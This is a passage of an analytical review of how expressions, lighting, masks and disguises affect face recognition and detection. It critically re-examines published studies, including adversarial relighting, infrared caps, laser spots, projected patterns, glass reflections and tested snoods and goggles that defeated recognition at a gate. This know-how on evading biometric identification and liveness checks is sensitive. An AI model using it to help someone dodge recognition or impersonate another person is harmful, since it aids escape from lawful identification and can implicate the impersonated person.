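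Matching two faces that show different emotions can be harder than matching an emotional face to a neutral one. When the query photograph showed disgust and the database photograph showed surprise, VGG16 succeeded 35.8 percent of the time and ResNet-50 77.8 percent. A neutral reference photograph is therefore a sensible choice even for a system that will be used on many expressions.

Merkle and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that sadness, like disgust, can change scores significantly. The distances don't support that when the reference is neutral, because sad faces were among the closest to neutral for all three networks. Sadness was also the expression closest to neutral in the Saudi measurements.

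Expressions hardly affected the distances between strangers' faces. Peña and colleagues conclude that people can't use expressions to impersonate someone else but can easily use them to dodge recognition. The first conclusion is reasonable for a random pair of strangers, though nobody in the experiment tried to copy another person's characteristic smile. "Easily" is too strong for the best network, whose success rate never fell below 99.2 percent across all 42 combinations of query and expression.

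However, this identification test had no threshold. A photograph of the right person could be closer to the query than any stranger's and still be too far away to count as a match in a real system.

The same photographs would also suit a test of age and sex classifiers. These classifiers don't compare a face with a stored photograph, so an expression affects their output directly. A broad smile deepens the creases beside the eyes, as ageing does, so an age estimator that has learned to link creases with age might give a higher estimate for a laughing face. The photographs show 230 people with seven expressions each, so a researcher could record how much each person's estimated age changes between expressions.

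### Rare expressions in the training photographs

According to NIST's *The 2017 IARPA Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC)*, developers designed face recognition networks largely to handle the variation in pose, lighting and expression found in press and social media photographs. People rarely look frightened or disgusted in these photographs.

Peña and colleagues used commercial software to label the expressions in six large collections. In each collection, 61 to 84 percent of the faces were neutral, and neutral and happy faces together made up 87 to 96 percent. Sad faces made up at most 0.3 percent and fearful faces at most 0.1 percent. On a conference poster, Peña and colleagues added three more collections, which were 65 to 82 percent neutral and had almost no fearful faces. Test sets have the same shortage. In Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set of about 13,000 photographs,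 the software labeled only about 40 as sad.

The results give only weak support to the team's plausible expectation that networks do worse on expressions that are rare in training. In VGGFace2, disgusted faces are ten times as common as sad ones (2.0 versus 0.2 percent), yet both networks trained on it placed disgusted faces much further from neutral than sad ones. MS-Celeb-1M has almost no fearful faces and 5.7 percent happy ones, but LResNet100E-IR placed them at nearly the same distance from neutral (0.56 and 0.55 respectively). The software may have mislabelled some faces, but only large errors would reverse these comparisons.

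The part of the face that an expression deforms may matter more than how often the expression appears in training. Disgust wrinkles the nose and raises the upper lip, near the middle of the crop, which Ozturk and colleagues and Borsukiewicz and colleagues both found especially important for matching. Surprise raises the eyebrows and lowers the jaw but barely changes the nose. This would explain why surprise affected the scores so little, even though it can change a face a lot to a human eye.

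### The same scream in five systems

De Freitas Pereira and colleagues tested expressions with a threshold, as a real verification system would. They used Multi-PIE, a set of studio photographs that includes smiles, surprise, squints, disgust and screams. They made each person's reference by averaging the embeddings of five neutral photographs.

The researchers set each system's threshold on one group of 64 people, so that the system accepted 0.1 percent of comparisons between different people, and then measured its errors on 65 others. Each system used the same threshold for every expression. This is stricter than choosing a threshold for each expression, and more realistic, because in real use nobody knows in advance that someone will scream.

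| System | FNMR for "scream" | FNMR for the other expressions |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace-100 | About 1% | About 1% |
| Zoo-AttentionNet | About 1% | About 1% |
| Idiap-Resnet50 | 12.3% | About 1% |
| Facenet-Sandberg | 49% | High for almost all |
| 2014-ISV | 59% | High for almost all |

The last system, 2014-ISV, performed best overall in the team's earlier study and does not use a neural network. Facenet-Sandberg dates from 2015 and Idiap-Resnet50 from 2020. The false match rate stayed close to 0.1 percent for every system and expression, which agrees with Peña and colleagues' finding that expressions do not make strangers look alike to a network.

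A claim that screaming defeats face recognition would therefore be roughly true of Facenet-Sandberg but false of ArcFace-100. A low error rate on milder expressions doesn't show that a network can handle screams. Idiap-Resnet50 matched the two strongest networks on smiles and squints but failed about twelve times as often on screams. Idiap-Resnet50 and ArcFace-100 were both trained with the ArcFace loss function, so even closely related networks can differ this much.

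De Freitas Pereira and colleagues were surprised that ArcFace-100 did so well, since nothing in its training focused on expressions. They call the problem "practically solved" by that network when only the expression changes. But the test conditions were favourable. The team marked the landmarks by hand, so a scream couldn't cause a detection or alignment error, and five reference photographs are more than many systems have. The test group also had only 65 people, so a rate of 1 percent can't be very precise.

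For the strongest networks, other everyday changes matter much more than expression. In the same study, ArcFace-100 rejected about 35 percent of neutral faces in full profile and about 65 percent of those from distant surveillance cameras, where faces were only about 20 pixels high. A person shouting at a camera in a station may also be far away and turned to one side. Peña and colleagues expect expressions to do more harm in such combinations than in their own clean photographs, but neither experiment measured this.

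Kang, Chen and colleagues (*OODFace*, 2024) tested 19 recognition models and three commercial services on altered versions of standard test photographs. They used generative models to add smiles, frowns and other expressions at five strengths, and made similar changes to age, head pose, accessories and make-up. Models that were more accurate on the original photographs also tended to withstand these changes better. Accuracy on the originals did not predict how well a model withstood noise, blur or bad weather.

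That pattern covers all the changes in appearance together, so it may not hold equally well for expressions. In edited faces, unlike posed ones, the generator may also slightly alter the person's identity along with the expression, which would make a correct model appear to fail.

### Grimaces made to avoid a match

Someone who wants to avoid recognition can try any facial expression, not just sadness or surprise, on a recognition program and keep the ones that work.

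Damer, Wainakh and colleagues (2018) introduced their study of this kind of dodging, *CrazyFaces*, with a story. A man on a police blacklist wants to take a train to a concert, but the station has a new face identification system, and the police have photographs of him from an earlier arrest. A friend builds him a recognition program from open-source parts. He practises in front of it, looking for a "crazy face" that it will not identify as him, then sets off for the station without any props.

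Merkle and colleagues report that people can perform extreme grimaces that prevent state-of-the-art systems from recognising them. This goes further than the tests on posed emotions, because the grimaces were meant to defeat the system. They give the result in only one sentence, without saying how many people can make such a grimace or how often it works. The systems also date from 2018 or earlier, and the gap between Facenet-Sandberg and ArcFace-100 shows how much the choice of system can matter.

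*Advanced analyses of CrazyFaces attacks on face identification systems* (Chen, 2020), a bachelor's thesis at the Technical University of Darmstadt, starts with a fictional criminal who has repeatedly escaped surveillance cameras by changing his expression. Like the designers in the study by Petrelli and colleagues, he chooses his disguise by testing it, but a bank's cameras identify him because the bank uses a different recognition system. Practice on one system may not help against another. Chen then asks whether a few expressions could defeat most leading systems.

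In the test of posed emotions by Peña and colleagues, all three networks had the most trouble with disgust, then anger, then fear, so an expression that is hard for one network is likely to be relatively hard for others. The failure rates did not carry over from one network to another, though. VGG16 often failed on disgusted faces, while LResNet100E-IR almost never did.

Video of a moving person also provides many frames, any of which may produce a match. Suppose a grimace prevents a match in 59 percent of frames, the highest rate in the Multi-PIE test. If the frames were independent, ten frames would all fail to match only 0.5 percent of the time, since $0.59^{10} \approx 0.005$. Frames of one grimace look very similar, so the true figure would be higher, though no more than 59 percent. It would depend on how steadily the person holds the expression, because a single relaxed frame may be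 enough for a match.

### People make the opposite mistake

People also have trouble with expressions on faces they don't know. Redfern and Benton (2017), in *Expressive Faces Confuse Identity*, gave 85 students 40 cards, each showing a man's face from a film, and asked them to make one pile for each man. The cards showed two actors, with 20 pictures of each. None of the students knew the actors or were told how many men there were.

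Some students started with a pack of neutral faces and others with a pack of expressive ones. Each card was paired with one in the other pack from the same scene and camera position, so the two matched in light, hair and age and differed mainly in expression. A separate group of 40 people had rated how expressive the pictures were.

The students made too many piles with either pack because they often mistook pictures of one actor for pictures of different men. The expressive pack made them more likely to confuse the two actors, but it did not increase the number of piles. Of the 42 who began with the expressive pack, 38 put both actors in the same pile at least once, compared with 21 of the 43 who began with the neutral pack.

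Expressions increased the students' false matches and left their false non-matches roughly unchanged. In recognition networks, expressions increased false non-matches instead. One possible reason is that a network's threshold is fixed, so it rejects a true match when the face changes a lot. A person sorting cards can relax their standard when the pictures vary more, and then also accepts photos of other people.

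This is only one experiment, with two actors, and people and machines did very different tasks. Redfern and Benton also list earlier studies in which expressions helped people recognise unfamiliar faces, hindered them or made no difference.

Most of the difficulty disappears when people know the faces. In an earlier card-sorting experiment by Jenkins and colleagues, people who knew the faces sorted them almost perfectly. In Medical Xpress' *Guess who?* (2017), Redfern says that expressions stop hindering recognition as we learn a face and "how it expresses itself".

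A police reviewer checking a list of candidates for an unknown suspect normally isn't familiar with the suspect's face. If the suspect was grimacing, a weak recognition system is more likely to leave the right person off the list, and the reviewer may be more likely to accept the wrong one.

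## Shadows, uneven light and projected light

Lighting can change a photograph of a still face as much as a grimace does. A window on one side, a lamp overhead or a screen in a dark room can leave some features too dark or too bright for a camera to record. Many early recognition programs failed on such pictures. Recent networks handle side light in a studio well, but there is less evidence about near-darkness and hard sunlight. Researchers have also tested light deliberately aimed or computed to change the recognition result, mostly on very few people.

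### How light changes the picture

The brightness of a pixel depends on how much light reaches that point on the face and how much of it the skin, hair or lip reflects. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition*, write this as

$$\mathbf{I} = \mathbf{R} \odot f(\mathbf{N}, \mathbf{L})$$

Here $\mathbf{I}$ is the picture, $\mathbf{R}$ is the share of light that each point reflects, and $f$ gives the shading, which depends on the direction each point faces ($\mathbf{N}$) and on the lighting ($\mathbf{L}$). The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel.

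The brightness a camera records is the light reaching a surface multiplied by the fraction the surface reflects. If skin reflects 50 percent of the light and a shadow lets through 40 percent of the lamp's light, the skin's brightness is 0.20, the same as stubble that reflects 20 percent in full light. A network has to infer from the surrounding pixels whether it is seeing shadow or stubble, and a sharp shadow edge beside the nose or under the lip can look like part of the face. Passport-style photographs therefore have to meet rules about shadows. According to Merkle and colleagues, one international standard forbids extreme dark shadows, especially around the nose and mouth, in the eye sockets and between mouth and chin.

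Very dark and very bright areas cause a different problem, because they contain almost no detail. A draft standard from 2022 measures under-exposure as the share of face pixels with brightness below 8 on a 0–255 scale, and over-exposure as the share above 246. Software can brighten a black eye socket, but it can't restore detail the camera never recorded.

Side light can leave one half of a face black and the other bright while the average brightness stays normal, so the draft standard also compares the two halves. *EventFace* (2026) reports an example in which an ordinary colour photograph taken in strong side light had a similarity of only 0.16 to a photograph of the same person in normal indoor light. That is one picture, in a paper that proposes a different type of camera, so 0.16 is not a typical value.

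Exposure can also suit some skin tones better than others. If a camera's setting gives a light-skinned cheek a brightness of 200, a dark-skinned cheek that reflects a quarter as much light has a brightness of 50, ignoring the adjustments that cameras make afterwards. A shadow that blocks nine-tenths of the light reduces these values to 20 and 5, and only the second counts as under-exposed. If the photographer sets the exposure for the darker cheek, the lighter one may become a white patch.

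*True to Tone?* (2026) found a similar imbalance in the skin-tone error of virtual humans made from photographs. When the researchers changed the lighting, the median error for the darkest of six skin-tone groups rose from 11 to 54, while the error for the two lightest groups stayed almost the same. The study used computer renderings and didn't test whether a recognition system would have made more mistakes.

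### From the Yale photographs to recent networks

Much of the older evidence comes from Extended Yale B, a set of laboratory photographs of faces lit by a single lamp from different directions. Researchers usually divide it into five subsets, from nearly frontal light to extreme angles. *Hybrid second-order gradient histogram based global low-rank sparse regression* (2025) used 2,414 of the photographs, showing 38 people, and trained several methods on subset 1 before testing them on subsets 4 and 5. On subset 5, three methods that don't use neural networks named the right person only 28.8 to 36.7 percent of the time, compared with 2.6 percent for guessing.

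The publication is recent, but those three methods are no longer current. Neural networks did not immediately solve the problem either. Merkle and colleagues cite a test by Gazi and colleagues in which the accuracy of two neural networks already fell significantly on subset 3 and drastically on subsets 4 and 5. Evening out the light and raising the contrast helped considerably, but accuracy stayed well below what the networks achieved in good light.

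De Freitas Pereira and colleagues tested lighting in the same way as expressions, using the AR face set, which includes photographs with a lamp on the left, on the right or on both sides. The more recent networks, ArcFace-100, Zoo-AttentionNet and Idiap-Resnet50, each had an FNMR of around 1 percent, while the lighting severely affected the 2014 system.

As with expressions, hand-marked eye positions kept detection errors out of the results, and the test group was small (43 people). Still, the difference from the 2014 system is far too large to be due to chance in the sample.

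The team also used The Good, the Bad & the Ugly, a set of 8,638 frontal photographs of 782 people, divided into three levels of difficulty, mainly by lighting. ArcFace-100 did best on all three. At very strict thresholds, the networks did better on the "Ugly" photographs than on the "Bad" ones. The labels no longer match what is difficult for a network, so a good score on an old "hard lighting" test may be weak evidence that a network can handle the lighting that causes trouble now.

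*Rethinking Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) suggests that finding a face in the dark is still hard. It ran a modern detector, YOLOv8, on DarkFace, a public set of night-time photographs. Brightening the pictures first did not always help, because some methods whitened parts of them or damaged their structure. A face counted as found if the area shared by the detector's box and the correct box was at least 30, 50 or 70 percent of the area they covered together. At 70 percent, the scores of all the methods dropped substantially. Even when YOLOv8 detected a face, it often placed the box imprecisely.

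*LFD* (2026) compared lighting conditions for face verification with a lensless camera, which uses software to reconstruct the picture. Verification worked noticeably better with light from the ceiling, the front and the right together than outdoors or with a lamp far to the right. An ordinary camera would probably give the same order, but the size of the gap may differ because poor light also harms the lensless camera's reconstruction.

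### What the test of commercial detectors measured

In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021) tested the detectors of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. One of the four collections they used had 21,444 frames from videos of paid actors, labeled for lighting and each person's skin type. The error rate was 12.5 percent for dimly lit frames and 7.8 percent for bright ones.

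These figures reflect changes in the number of faces detected after a frame was damaged, not the shares of faces missed in dim and bright light. The team added 15 kinds of artificial damage to each frame, such as noise, blur and fake snow, at five strengths. They counted an error whenever a detector found a different number of faces in the damaged copy than in the original. If a detector missed a face in both because the room was too dark, that counted as correct. Merkle and colleagues cite the study as evidence that poor light raises detection errors. More exactly, it found that added damage changed the face count more often in dimly lit pictures.

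That is still useful to know, because dim light and noise usually occur together. A camera in a dark room collects little light, so random sensor variation makes up more of the picture. Noise was also one of the kinds of damage that became much more harmful in dim frames.

The overall error rate was higher for people with darker skin, 9.7 percent compared with 8.5 percent. Dim light didn't widen this gap. The odds of an error were 9 percent higher for darker skin in bright frames and 3 percent higher in dim ones. This doesn't rule out the exposure problem described above, because the measure ignores faces that were already too dark to detect. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) added academic detectors to the comparison and again found more errors in dim lighting and for darker skin.

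Amazon's attribute estimates worsened more than its face detection did. The service gave the wrong gender for 9.1 percent of the original frames and 21.6 percent of the damaged ones, and its average age error rose from 5.9 to 8.3 years. The team tested the services in May 2021, so the current versions may be more accurate.

### Relighting a face to defeat recognition

Zhang and colleagues asked how much more lighting can harm face recognition when software chooses it to mislead the model than when it varies naturally. Their program described a photograph's lighting with nine numbers and adjusted them to make the face less similar to the original. It could change broad areas of light and shade, but not individual pixels.

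They tested FaceNet, ArcFace and CosFace, three well-known recognition models, on photographs from CelebA and VGGFace2. They measured the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a random pair of photographs of the same person scores higher than a random pair of different people. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the CelebA results for the strongest relighting. The random and computed changes had the same upper limit.

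| Lighting | FaceNet | ArcFace | CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.997 | 0.946 | 0.961 |
| Random change | 0.951 | 0.877 | 0.884 |
| Change computed against FaceNet | 0.725 | 0.730 | 0.733 |

FaceNet rated a pair of strangers as more alike than a pair of photographs of the same person about 0.4 percent of the time in the original light, 5 percent after random relighting and 28 percent after computed relighting. The direction and pattern of the light therefore mattered much more than the amount of change. The light computed against FaceNet was also effective against the other two models. At the weakest setting, however, computed light lowered FaceNet's AUC by only 0.002.

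The team then tried the idea on one volunteer, using a bulb on a robotic arm to imitate the computed light. Similarity fell from 0.71 to 0.31 in the digitally relit photograph, but only to 0.59 with the real bulb. The real bulb produced less than a third of the digital drop, and the faces would still match at the threshold of 0.40 used in earlier examples. We can't tell from one attempt on one person how typical this gap is.

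### Infrared spots

Some cameras record infrared light, which people can't see. In *Invisible Mask*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018) used small lamps under the peak of a cap to cast spots of this light on the wearer's face. They report a 100 percent success rate for dodging and over 70 percent for impersonation, but the two figures come from very different tests.

The dodging result comes from a five-second video of one wearer. The infrared light stopped a single program from finding a face in any frame, so the failure was in detection, not recognition. A newer detector might have found the face.

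For impersonation, the team first simulated the spots on photographs of three people and compared the altered images with photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild. FaceNet measures the squared distance between two embeddings, and the threshold of 1.242 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.38. The results depended heavily on how similar the two people already were.

| Similarity before adding spots | Simulated impersonations that reached the threshold |
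|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.38 | 73–76% |
| 0.23 to 0.30 | 47–48% |
| 0.15 to 0.23 | 14–19% |

The headline figure of over 70 percent applies only to the first group, people whose FaceNet similarity scores were already just below the threshold. The team left out pairs that were less similar than those in the last row. The spots raised similarity by about 0.115 on average, which is enough to cross the threshold only for pairs that start close to it.

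In the physical test, one wearer tried to impersonate four people from the first group and succeeded each time. The wearer had up to ten minutes per person and could watch the distance change while adjusting the lamps, which would not be possible with a stranger's system. The team didn't recruit more people because it feared that the infrared light, which it estimated was about 50 percent stronger than sunlight, could injure them.

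In 2024, Wang, Liu and colleagues proposed an attack using glasses with infrared lasers. They wrote that earlier attacks with objects or light often looked suspicious, were sensitive to the surroundings or had limited success in practice.

### A spot of visible light and an unstable baseline

In *Adversarial Attack on Facial Recognition using Visible Light*, Frearson and Nguyen (2020) also began with an infrared cap. In a preliminary photograph, the cap lowered the detector's confidence but raised the recognition system's confidence in the wearer's identity. They then switched to a small green laser spot.

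The only test subject was Frearson. The recognition system, based on FaceNet, had learned from 24 photographs of Frearson and photographs of 1,150 other people. The team presented ten tests, each with a front, left and right view, and compared confidence before and after adding the spot. Confidence fell in eight of the ten front views, seven of the left and six of the right. Where it fell, it dropped by an average of 28.5 percent of its starting value.

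However, the system's confidence varied widely even without the laser, with the same person in the same place. According to the text, it ranged from 19.7 to 82.5 percent, but the team's tables include a lower value, 8.3 percent for one right view.

With a baseline like this, one photograph before and one after are not enough to measure an effect. If the first scores 80 percent and the second 55, the laser may have caused the fall, or the second photograph may have been a less favourable one. In one pair of front views without any laser, Frearson and Nguyen found that a slight head movement lowered confidence by 19.8 percent.

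Averaging only the tests in which confidence fell makes the effect look even larger. If the laser did nothing, confidence would still fall in about half of the tests, and the average of those falls would look like an effect of the laser. Across all ten front views, average confidence fell 7.5 percentage points, from 59.1 to 51.6 percent. Individual changes ranged from a fall of 29 points to a rise of 39, so ten tests are too few to distinguish the average drop from zero.

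In the tables, front-view confidence without the laser averaged 70.5 percent in the six daytime tests and 42.0 percent in the four night tests under household lamps. This 28-point difference is almost four times the average change with the laser. Other things also differed between these tests, including a hat in two of them, but ordinary room light may well have mattered more than the attack.

The laser may still have had some effect, since confidence in the front view fell in all six daytime tests, by 14 points on average. To find out whether the laser was responsible, the team would have needed many pairs of photographs taken the same way with the laser off. Instead, it chose the ten tests, from a pool of 60, in which the head had moved least between photographs. That was a sensible way to try to reduce the variation, but it doesn't measure how much remained.

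The study also counted any drop in confidence as a success, but a drop such as the one from 72 to 59 percent in the first front view does not necessarily change which name the classifier ranks first.

### Projected patterns

A projector can cast a pattern onto a face and change the pattern within seconds. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) explored dodging and impersonation this way with 50 people, two open-source recognition systems and one commercial system, a much broader test than in most work on light.

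Later researchers tried to reduce how much of the attack's effect is lost between the computer and the real face. *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System* (2025) adapted its patterns to the resolution and colours of the equipment. Similarity to the impersonated person was on average only 14 percent lower in physical tests than in digital ones. This result is not directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' result with a bulb, though it looks far better. Their figure was the share of a fall in similarity that survived, not the share of a similarity score.

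*ProjAttacker* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) goes further by modelling how projected light mixes with daylight, how skin reflects it and how a camera processes the result. The paper reports that the method works in digital and physical tests. Because projected light doesn't cover the face, the paper also presents the method as a way around *liveness checks*, programs that try to distinguish a live face from a photograph, screen or mask.

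According to the *Supplementary Material for ProjAttacker* (2025), the reflection model uses a curve for Asian skin only, so the patterns might work less well on other people. The team also asked 30 participants which of three attacks was the stealthiest, the most practical and the best-looking. The participants knew about such attacks and only compared them with each other, so we can't tell from their answers whether a guard would notice a person with a second face projected onto their own.

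Depth cameras may not fully protect against projected light. *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition* (Li et al., 2023) reports a high success rate for projected-light attacks on systems that recognise the three-dimensional shape of a face.

### The reflected face

Nineteenth-century theatres used a sheet of glass to make a reflected actor appear on stage as a ghost. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, placed glass between a camera and a face so that the camera saw the face through the glass and a reflection of someone else's face on top of it. Nobody has to compute a pattern for this, since the image is an ordinary photograph of another person. The camera receives a mixture of the two:

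$$I_{\text{captured}} = (1-R)\, I_{\text{original}} + R\, I_{\text{ghost}}$$

The glass reflected about 9 percent of the light ($R = 0.09$), so the ghost was faint when its source was as bright as the original face. The ghost contributed about half of the light only when its source was ten times as bright.

The study used 100 identities and 8,482 video frames at different brightness levels. The original faces were photographs on a laptop screen, not live people. The table shows how often five recognition models accepted a frame as somebody other than the original person, at a false match rate (FMR) of 5 percent.

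| Model | As anyone else | As the reflected person | As a third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 32.8% | 6.7% | 25.3% |
| VGG-Face | 26.7% | 6.1% | 20.4% |
| buffalo_l | 9.3% | 9.3% | 0.0% |
| AdaFace | 8.4% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| MagFace | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

ArcFace's 32.8 percent is the study's headline result, but most of those frames matched a third person who appeared in neither image. That is a serious error, but it is of little help to somebody trying to pass as a particular person. An FMR of 5 percent is also very permissive, because it accepts one in 20 comparisons between strangers even without a reflection. At an FMR of 1 percent, ArcFace never accepted a frame as the reflected person, while buffalo_l still did so in 7.3 percent of frames and AdaFace in 5.5 percent. MagFace almost never did, but it also rejected 14.8 percent of the genuine comparisons without a reflection.

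Fitzsimmons and Czajka also report that the attack gets past liveness checks. With the reflection at full strength, three such checks accepted 80 to 95 percent of the frames as live. But the checks were already failing without the reflection. They accepted 90 to 95 percent of the frames that lacked it, even though those frames showed photographs on a screen, which a liveness check is supposed to reject. With the reflection at full strength, two of the checks accepted fewer frames than they did without it, and the third accepted about the same share.

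Fitzsimmons and Czajka expect that using live volunteers would not change their main conclusions. This is plausible for the recognition models, which receive a flat picture either way. It is less certain for liveness checks, because a real face has depth, moves and reflects the light of the room.

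## Held and worn objects

Most objects near a face cover part of it, unlike the glass in the reflection experiment, which added a second face and left the first in view. People wear masks, scarves and sunglasses for ordinary reasons, and a few wear them to avoid recognition. Such coverings can cause anything from a few extra failures per hundred attempts to failure for most wearers, depending on the object, the software and the number of people in the database.

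An object can hide features that the network would have used, keep the detector from finding a face, or make the face resemble someone else's or fit a different label. Hidden features and failed detection mainly affect the wearer, but a false resemblance can harm the other person, because the system may return that person's name.

### Surgical masks

The largest tests of any worn object come from the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) of NIST tested 89 algorithms submitted before the pandemic. They digitally drew masks onto photographs of travellers entering the United States, then compared these with unmasked photographs from immigration applications. The test used 6.2 million images of about a million people.

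At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the best algorithms rejected about 0.3 percent of unmasked travellers. With the largest mask, which covered about 70 percent of the face, they rejected about 5 percent. Some algorithms that rejected fewer than 1 percent of unmasked travellers rejected 20 to 50 percent of masked ones.

*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (2020), a follow-up by the same team that November, added 65 newer algorithms. The table shows how many times higher the median algorithm's FNMR was with a mask than without one.

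| Top edge of the mask | Algorithms from before the pandemic | Algorithms submitted after mid-March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Below the nose | About 10 times | About 6 times |
| Typical position on the nose | About 25 times | About 20 times |
| Near the eyes | About 36 times | About 30 times |

Covering the nose caused much of the loss in accuracy, which fits earlier evidence that networks rely heavily on the middle of the face. Ngan and colleagues included the lowest mask position because a border officer or an app could prompt people to pull their masks down to just below the nose. For the newer algorithms, that would cut the median failure rate to roughly a third.

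Some developers quickly reduced their algorithms' errors on masked faces. Conference slides from NIST (2020) show one developer's failure rate falling from 43 percent before March 2020 to 5 percent in July. The median rate across all developers fell by only about a quarter, and some otherwise competitive algorithms still rejected 10 to 40 percent of masked travellers. In the best cases, a mask raised the false non-match rate (FNMR) from 0.3–0.5 percent to 2.4–5 percent, which is about the rate the best algorithms had on unmasked faces in mid-2017. These figures are six years old, and current algorithms probably do better.

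Masks also caused failures before any comparison took place. A few algorithms failed on nearly all the masked photographs, producing no embedding. NIST counts these cases as false non-matches, so its figures cover the whole process, not just the network.

A second attempt may not help someone wearing a mask either, because the mask hides the same features each time. Someone a gate rejects for a bad pose can look up and try again.

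When only one of the two photographs showed a mask, false matches usually became slightly rarer. When both people wore masks, most algorithms wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times as often at the same threshold, because the two photographs now shared a large, similar area unrelated to identity. A false match rate of 1 in 100,000 would rise to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

An airport could have this problem if it compared photos of masked passengers at check-in with photos of masked passengers at the gate. Many algorithms would wrongly reject fewer passengers, so the system would seem to be working well while the risk of accepting the wrong person rose unnoticed. The problem is avoidable, since one algorithm from Idemia and one from Pensees kept their false match rates roughly constant whether neither, one or both faces were masked.

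Each simulated mask was a single uniform colour, so two of them may look more alike than two real masks with different folds and prints. The software also added the masks after the camera had taken the picture, whereas a real black mask could lead the camera to brighten the whole image and overexpose the eyes. Even without this effect, many algorithms made more errors with black and red masks than with white and light-blue ones, and Ngan and colleagues don't know why.

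One suggested design detects a mask and then compares only the region around the eyes. A newer idea is to estimate how much of the face is covered and adjust the threshold accordingly. *PLGSA-Transformer* (2026) describes a model that does this, but during training the model learned only whether a face had a mask, not how much the mask covered. Its estimates for masked faces all fell between 0.43 and 0.52, so a threshold based on them will hardly change from one masked face to another. The estimates also did not separate right matches from wrong ones.

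### Sunglasses, scarves, hands and phones

*Hybrid second-order gradient histogram based global low-rank sparse regression* reports that its method correctly identified 99.4 percent of people wearing sunglasses and 96.1 percent of people wearing scarves in the AR face dataset. Several older methods in the same comparison also did well with sunglasses but did much worse with scarves.

The AR result doesn't show that the mouth and chin matter more than the eyes, because a scarf covers a much larger area. It therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the studies in which covering both eyes did more harm than covering the mouth. The test conditions also made recognition easier, since the method had eight uncovered photographs of each person, taken in the same studio, and everyone in the test was in the database.

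The method also matters a great deal. *A Combined Feature-Based Framework for Disguise and Spoofing Detection in Face Recognition* (2026) cites a simple classifier based on skin features that reached 45.8 percent on the AR set. It also cites an older method that used only the region around the eyes and reached 87.5 percent on a set of Yale photographs. That region can evidently provide much of the information needed to recognize someone in a scarf or mask.

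Hands and phones can cover different parts of the face, so their effect depends on which part they cover. A phone against the ear mostly covers the cheek and should do less harm than a hand across the nose.

A hand over the mouth and chin hides about as much of the face as a mask below the nose. Masks of this kind, drawn by software, raised the median FNMR six- to tenfold. The software changed nothing else in the picture, but people who hold up a hand or a phone also tend to turn or tilt their heads, so this result may understate how much held objects raise FNMR.

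### Seven disguises, three locations

Petrelli and colleagues tested disguises on people walking towards a camera, not on edited photographs. Six product designers came up with 120 ideas in a two-hour workshop. The researchers tried 50 of them on themselves in spring 2021 and kept only the 19 that defeated every combination of camera and recognition model they had.

According to the team, all the successful ideas hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose. Masks and false facial parts that left this region visible failed. The final seven disguises were:

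- three *snoods*, tubes of thin fabric pulled up over the face, printed with blobs, lines or crosses;
- a pair of dusty safety goggles, which had stopped a researcher's phone from unlocking;
- glasses with four points of light aimed at the camera;
- a "halo hat", a straw hat with white lamps under the brim;
- a "rainbow hat", a cap that casts moving coloured light on the face.

In a preliminary test, 14 white participants walked through a hall, a corridor and a simulated access gate. At the gate, with a camera straight ahead, both recognition models identified everyone without a disguise, and they exceeded 70 percent for seven of the disguise conditions. In the hall, where the camera hung high in a corner, the better model passed 70 percent only for bare faces and the unlit halo hat. In the corridor, which had a row of spotlights, it passed 70 percent only for those two and the lined snood.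 The other model didn't reach 70 percent in either place, even for bare faces.

Height, angle and patchy light therefore had much of the effect of a disguise even when nobody was wearing one. The corridor result for the lined snood is odd, because that snood was among the most effective disguises in the larger test that followed.

### Results at the gate

The larger test used only the gate, the setting most favourable to the software. It had 39 participants: 22 white people from Europe and the Middle East, 9 brown people from India and 8 black people from Nigeria. Everyone walked towards the camera in 11 conditions: without a disguise, in each snood, in the goggles, and in each of the three illuminated disguises with the light off and on. This gave 429 video clips.

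The team ran every clip through 54 configurations of the open-source program DeepFace, covering every combination of six recognition models, three detectors and three ways of measuring the distance between embeddings. The database held one good frontal photograph of each participant. The program compared two frames per second of each clip with the database and took the most frequent match as the person's identity. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of people identified correctly by the best configuration for that cell.

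| Condition | White (22 people) | Brown (9 people) | Black (8 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 100 | 89 | 88 |
| Halo hat, light off | 82 | 89 | 88 |
| Halo hat, light on | 55 | 78 | 75 |
| Rainbow hat, light off | 64 | 78 | 62 |
| Rainbow hat, light on | 68 | 89 | 75 |
| Glasses, light off | 73 | 89 | 62 |
| Glasses, light on | 59 | 89 | 62 |
| Snood with crosses | 48 | 56 | 50 |
| Goggles | 40 | 44 | 43 |
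| Snood with blobs | 33 | 33 | 25 |
| Snood with lines | 18 | 33 | 25 |

The snoods and goggles were the most effective disguises in every group, and none of them needs a battery. Smaller differences in the table mean little because one person accounts for 11 percentage points in the brown group and 12.5 in the black group. The scores of 89 and 88 percent without a disguise each reflect a single failure.

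The glasses results also show why tests of a disguise need a control. For white participants, accuracy fell from 100 to 73 percent with the unlit glasses and to 59 percent with the light on. Without the unlit condition, the whole drop would have seemed to come from the light.

Petrelli and colleagues conclude that the lit hats made black participants easier to recognise, the opposite of the intended effect, but their figures for the halo hat don't support this. When the light came on, accuracy for black participants fell from 88 to 75 percent with the halo hat and rose from 62 to 75 percent with the rainbow hat. Each change is a difference of one person out of eight.

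The halo hat had a much larger effect on white participants, for whom the rate fell from 82 to 55 percent, a difference of six people out of 22. The team attributes this to bright light, which washes out the nose and outline of a pale face but makes the features of a dark face more visible. That agrees with what is known about exposure. The data support the claim that the hat had a weaker effect on darker skin, but not that it had the opposite effect.

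### How far to trust the percentages

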